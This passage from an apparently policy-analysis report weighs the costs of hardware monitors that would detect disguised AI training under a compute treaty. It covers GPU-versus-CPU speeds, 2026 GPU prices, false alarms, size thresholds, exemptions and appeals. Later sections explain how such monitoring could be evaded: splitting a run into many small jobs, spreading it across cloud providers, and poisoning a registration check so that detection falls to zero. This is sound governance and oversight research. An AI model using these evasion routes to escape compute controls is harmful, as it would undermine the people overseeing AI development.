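*Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* reports that, on a server with four Intel GPUs and two 56-core CPUs, GROMACS ran about four times as fast with the GPUs as without them. At a quarter of the speed, a protein simulation that now takes 28 hours would take almost five days. A simulation of two merging black holes ran about twelve times as fast with the GPUs and did about fifteen times as much work per unit of energy. The advantage narrowed when the program gave each GPU only small pieces of work, and for small GROMACS simulations the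 CPUs alone were at least as energy-efficient. Welch and colleagues also found that LUMI's AMD GPUs were less energy-efficient than some CPU-based machines.

The best comparison for airflow comes from a public contest. *The First OpenFOAM HPC Challenge (OHC-1)* (Lesnik, Olenik and Wasserman, 2026) reports 237 results from 12 organizations that simulated the air around the same car. Some used the standard version of OpenFOAM, a widely used flow program, on CPUs. Others could modify the software or use GPUs. The best modified runs cut the time per calculation step by up to 72 percent, making them about 3.6 times as fast, and versions that ran entirely on GPUs were among the leaders.

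That figure overstates what the GPUs contributed, because some of the gain came from better software. The best performance per server rose by only 17 percent. OpenFOAM is limited by memory speed, and CPUs with fast memory built into the package did especially well. An engineering firm that lost its GPUs could therefore recover part of the lost speed by buying such CPUs. It could not keep gaining speed by adding more of them, because Lesnik and colleagues found that extra cores stop helping at roughly 10,000 cells per core, which is 6,500 cores for their smallest version of the car.

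| Work | With GPUs | Without GPUs | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics, GROMACS | four Intel GPUs and two CPUs | the same two CPUs | 4 times |
| Molecular dynamics, five programs | one GH200 | two 64-core CPUs | about 10 times |
| Black-hole merger | four Intel GPUs and two CPUs | the same two CPUs | 12 times |
| Airflow around a car | best modified runs | best standard CPU runs | up to 3.6 times |
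| Reacting gas | one A100 | 384 CPU cores | 10 times, with different programs |
| Heat-driven flow | one A100 | one CPU core | 92 times, with different programs |
| Film path tracing, Pixar | one GPU | CPU | 3.5 times |

A faster GPU run is not necessarily cheaper, because CPU cores are cheap to rent. The two comparisons of rental cost differ widely. In *JANC*, a million steps cost about $13 on the A100 and about $1,500 on the 384 CPU cores, more than a hundred times as much. In *Interpolation-supplemented lattice Boltzmann simulation of thermal convection on non-uniform meshes*, one unit of simulated time costs 2.83 yuan on the GPU and 3.71 yuan on the CPU, 31 percent more. Both papers compare a new GPU program with an older CPU program that solves the equations differently, so the cost differences can't be attributed to the hardware alone.

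For molecular dynamics, a middle estimate is that a chemist who had to move to CPUs would pay at least two to four times as much for the same simulation. Welch and colleagues found that a V100 was about as fast as 128 CPU cores, and an A100 is faster than a V100. At the two papers' prices, 128 cores cost 3.7 and 1.8 times as much as an A100. The chemist would also wait longer unless the program could use many servers at once.

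Some users depend on GPUs more than these ratios suggest. *Large-Scale Simulations of Turbulent Flows using Lattice Boltzmann Methods* (2025) describes a continuing switch on the German supercomputer HoreKa from many CPU servers to a few GPU servers. A single GPU server can simulate about a billion cells, more than many practical problems need. Moving back to CPUs would mean queuing for dozens of servers. Game developers cannot switch to CPUs, because they must test a game on the graphics cards its players own.

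### Replacement during a shortage

An owner who loses a card can try to buy another, but replacements are expensive in 2026. TechSpot (2026) tracked the lowest price of each card in stock in ten countries. In August, the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $4,900, 145 percent above its launch price. A studio replacing fifty of them would have paid $245,000, compared with about $100,000 at the launch price. Other cards averaged 28 percent above their launch prices.

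Prices kept rising after that. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35 percent increase in three months. In the United States, the price of the cheapest RTX 5050, an entry-level card, rose from $310 to $420 in one month, but it rose only a little in most other countries.

People who need a lot of graphics memory have paid the most. TechSpot found in August that US prices for several Nvidia cards with 16 gigabytes were about $300 above launch, compared with $120 to $150 for cards with 8. The increase was about $19 per gigabyte for the larger cards and $15 to $19 for the smaller ones, which fits TechSpot's explanation that memory has become more expensive. The RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, was $2,900 above launch, or about $91 per gigabyte, and memory costs can't explain most of that. TechSpot attributes the card's price largely to its memory size and its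 usefulness for AI, so film artists and simulation users are competing with AI developers to buy it.

These prices give a rough idea of what a cap on production could do. Peddie's count of graphics boards fell by 9.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while prices rose by about a third over nearly the same months. These figures don't isolate the effect of reduced supply, because memory costs rose at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages* also reports an analyst's suggestion that makers are raising prices by more than memory costs justify. The doubling of the RTX 4090's price in China in 2023 has similar problems as evidence.

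TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI data centers' demand for memory. A treaty that stopped companies from building those data centers would free memory and factory capacity, and might even make gaming cards cheaper than they are now. A production cap that counted gaming cards as AI chips would make them scarcer. For someone buying one card, whether gaming cards count as AI chips probably matters more than any monitor's error rate.

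### The danger averted and consent to the rule

Someone who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, can reasonably regard most of these costs as small. If the average false alarm cost $1,000, the 30,294 in the example would cost about $30 million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Preventing one training run with that risk would be worth far more than $30 million by the standards governments apply to road safety or medicine.

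Taken alone, this reasoning would justify investigating almost every job, which regulators don't have the staff to do. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold formula gives an alarm threshold of one in a million, and the monitor would flag so many jobs that regulators could do without a classifier.

When staff are limited, false alarms also cause inspectors to miss training jobs. If inspectors could investigate only 10,000 of the 40,184 alarms in the example and had no way to rank them, they would find about 2,460 of the 10,000 training jobs, even though the monitor flagged 9,890. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate to 90 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the monitor would raise 13,950 alarms, and the same inspectors would find about 6,450 training jobs. The second pair of rates is hypothetical, but even someone who cares only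 about catching training has good reason to want fewer false alarms.

Missed training runs also vary enormously in how dangerous they are. Most undeclared training is small, and missing it does no harm. A dangerous run probably needs many chips for a long time, which gives a monitor more chances to catch it, although a disguise that works on one chip may well work on a thousand. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on machines with several GPUs, but a much smaller share under some disguises on a single GPU. A regulator could therefore require strong evidence before flagging a small job without losing much protection. For large jobs, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence.

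The argument from consent is that people whom a monitor wrongly flags have a strong reason to oppose the rule. They did nothing to create the danger, and if errors cluster, the same few laboratories and studios will be flagged again and again, while everyone else gains a little safety that nobody can see. Monitoring also depends on cooperation. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an outside power probe requires physical access to the machine and probably a continuing presence on site. A university that has come to see inspectors as a nuisance can delay them in many lawful ways, and some of its researchers may prefer unregistered hardware.

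Rahman and Tajdari make the related claim that governments are more likely to adopt rules that protect the privacy of law-abiding users. There is little evidence for this political prediction, but it is plausible, and a treaty meant to last for decades should not lose a country over avoidable mistakes.

The danger argument seems strong enough to justify inquiries and short pauses, even many of them. It gives weaker support for forced disclosure or an indefinite shutdown after a single unexplained alarm, because less disruptive steps would usually settle the question with little added risk.

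### Remedies and the errors they reduce

Size thresholds reduce false alarms by exempting small jobs. On the supercomputer Perlmutter, about 85 percent of GPU jobs used one server with four A100s. Such a server running at half its 16-bit speed for two days does about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1 percent of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. If a monitor ignored these jobs and errors were equally common in jobs of all sizes, the false alarms in the example would fall from 30,294 to about 4,500.

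With a size threshold, an evader could hide a training run by dividing it into 93 such jobs or spreading it among several cloud providers. A regulator can limit this by adding up each user's jobs over time, but providers would have to share customer records to catch someone who used several of them. A size threshold also wouldn't exempt the largest simulations.

Registered exemptions reduce false alarms for particular programs. An owner would have a program checked once, and the monitor would then accept its usual pattern. But an owner who cheats during registration can increase misses, as Kimpson's declared-work check shows. The check sets its threshold from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training to them reduced detection of one disguised run to zero, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording. They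 should also run known training on the machine from time to time to check that the monitor still detects it. In this case, though, ordinary training still set off the monitor, so only a test that closely resembled the hidden run would have exposed the fault.

An appeal can reduce the harm from a false alarm and also prevent the next one. One of Kimpson's classifiers flagged every recording of a language model reading prompts, while another, whose examples of permitted work included similar recordings, flagged 4 percent. The two classifiers differed in other ways, but the result suggests that when an appeal succeeds, regulators should add the program to the classifier's examples of permitted work. Otherwise, a chemist could have to appeal repeatedly over the same program.

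Whether a job should keep running during an appeal depends on how fast it could do harm. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would do about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP during a two-day review, or 28 percent of the amount that requires monitoring, so letting the job continue is a small risk. The 20,480 chips that ICON used on JUPITER could complete a prohibited run in about 14 hours, so a regulator would need to pause a suspicious job of that size before reviewing it, and finish the review within hours.

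Compensation moves the cost of a false alarm from the user to the public, which benefits from the rule. It also gives the regulator a reason to count false alarms and set the threshold carefully, though it doesn't itself reduce either kind of misclassification. Compensating a user for a short pause would be cheap, since renting 16 A100s for a day costs a few hundred dollars at most. Lost hardware is also fairly easy to price, as long as the payment is based on the current market price and not the launch price. No payment would fully restore a secret, so for confidential work the money is better spent on inspection methods that don't reveal it.
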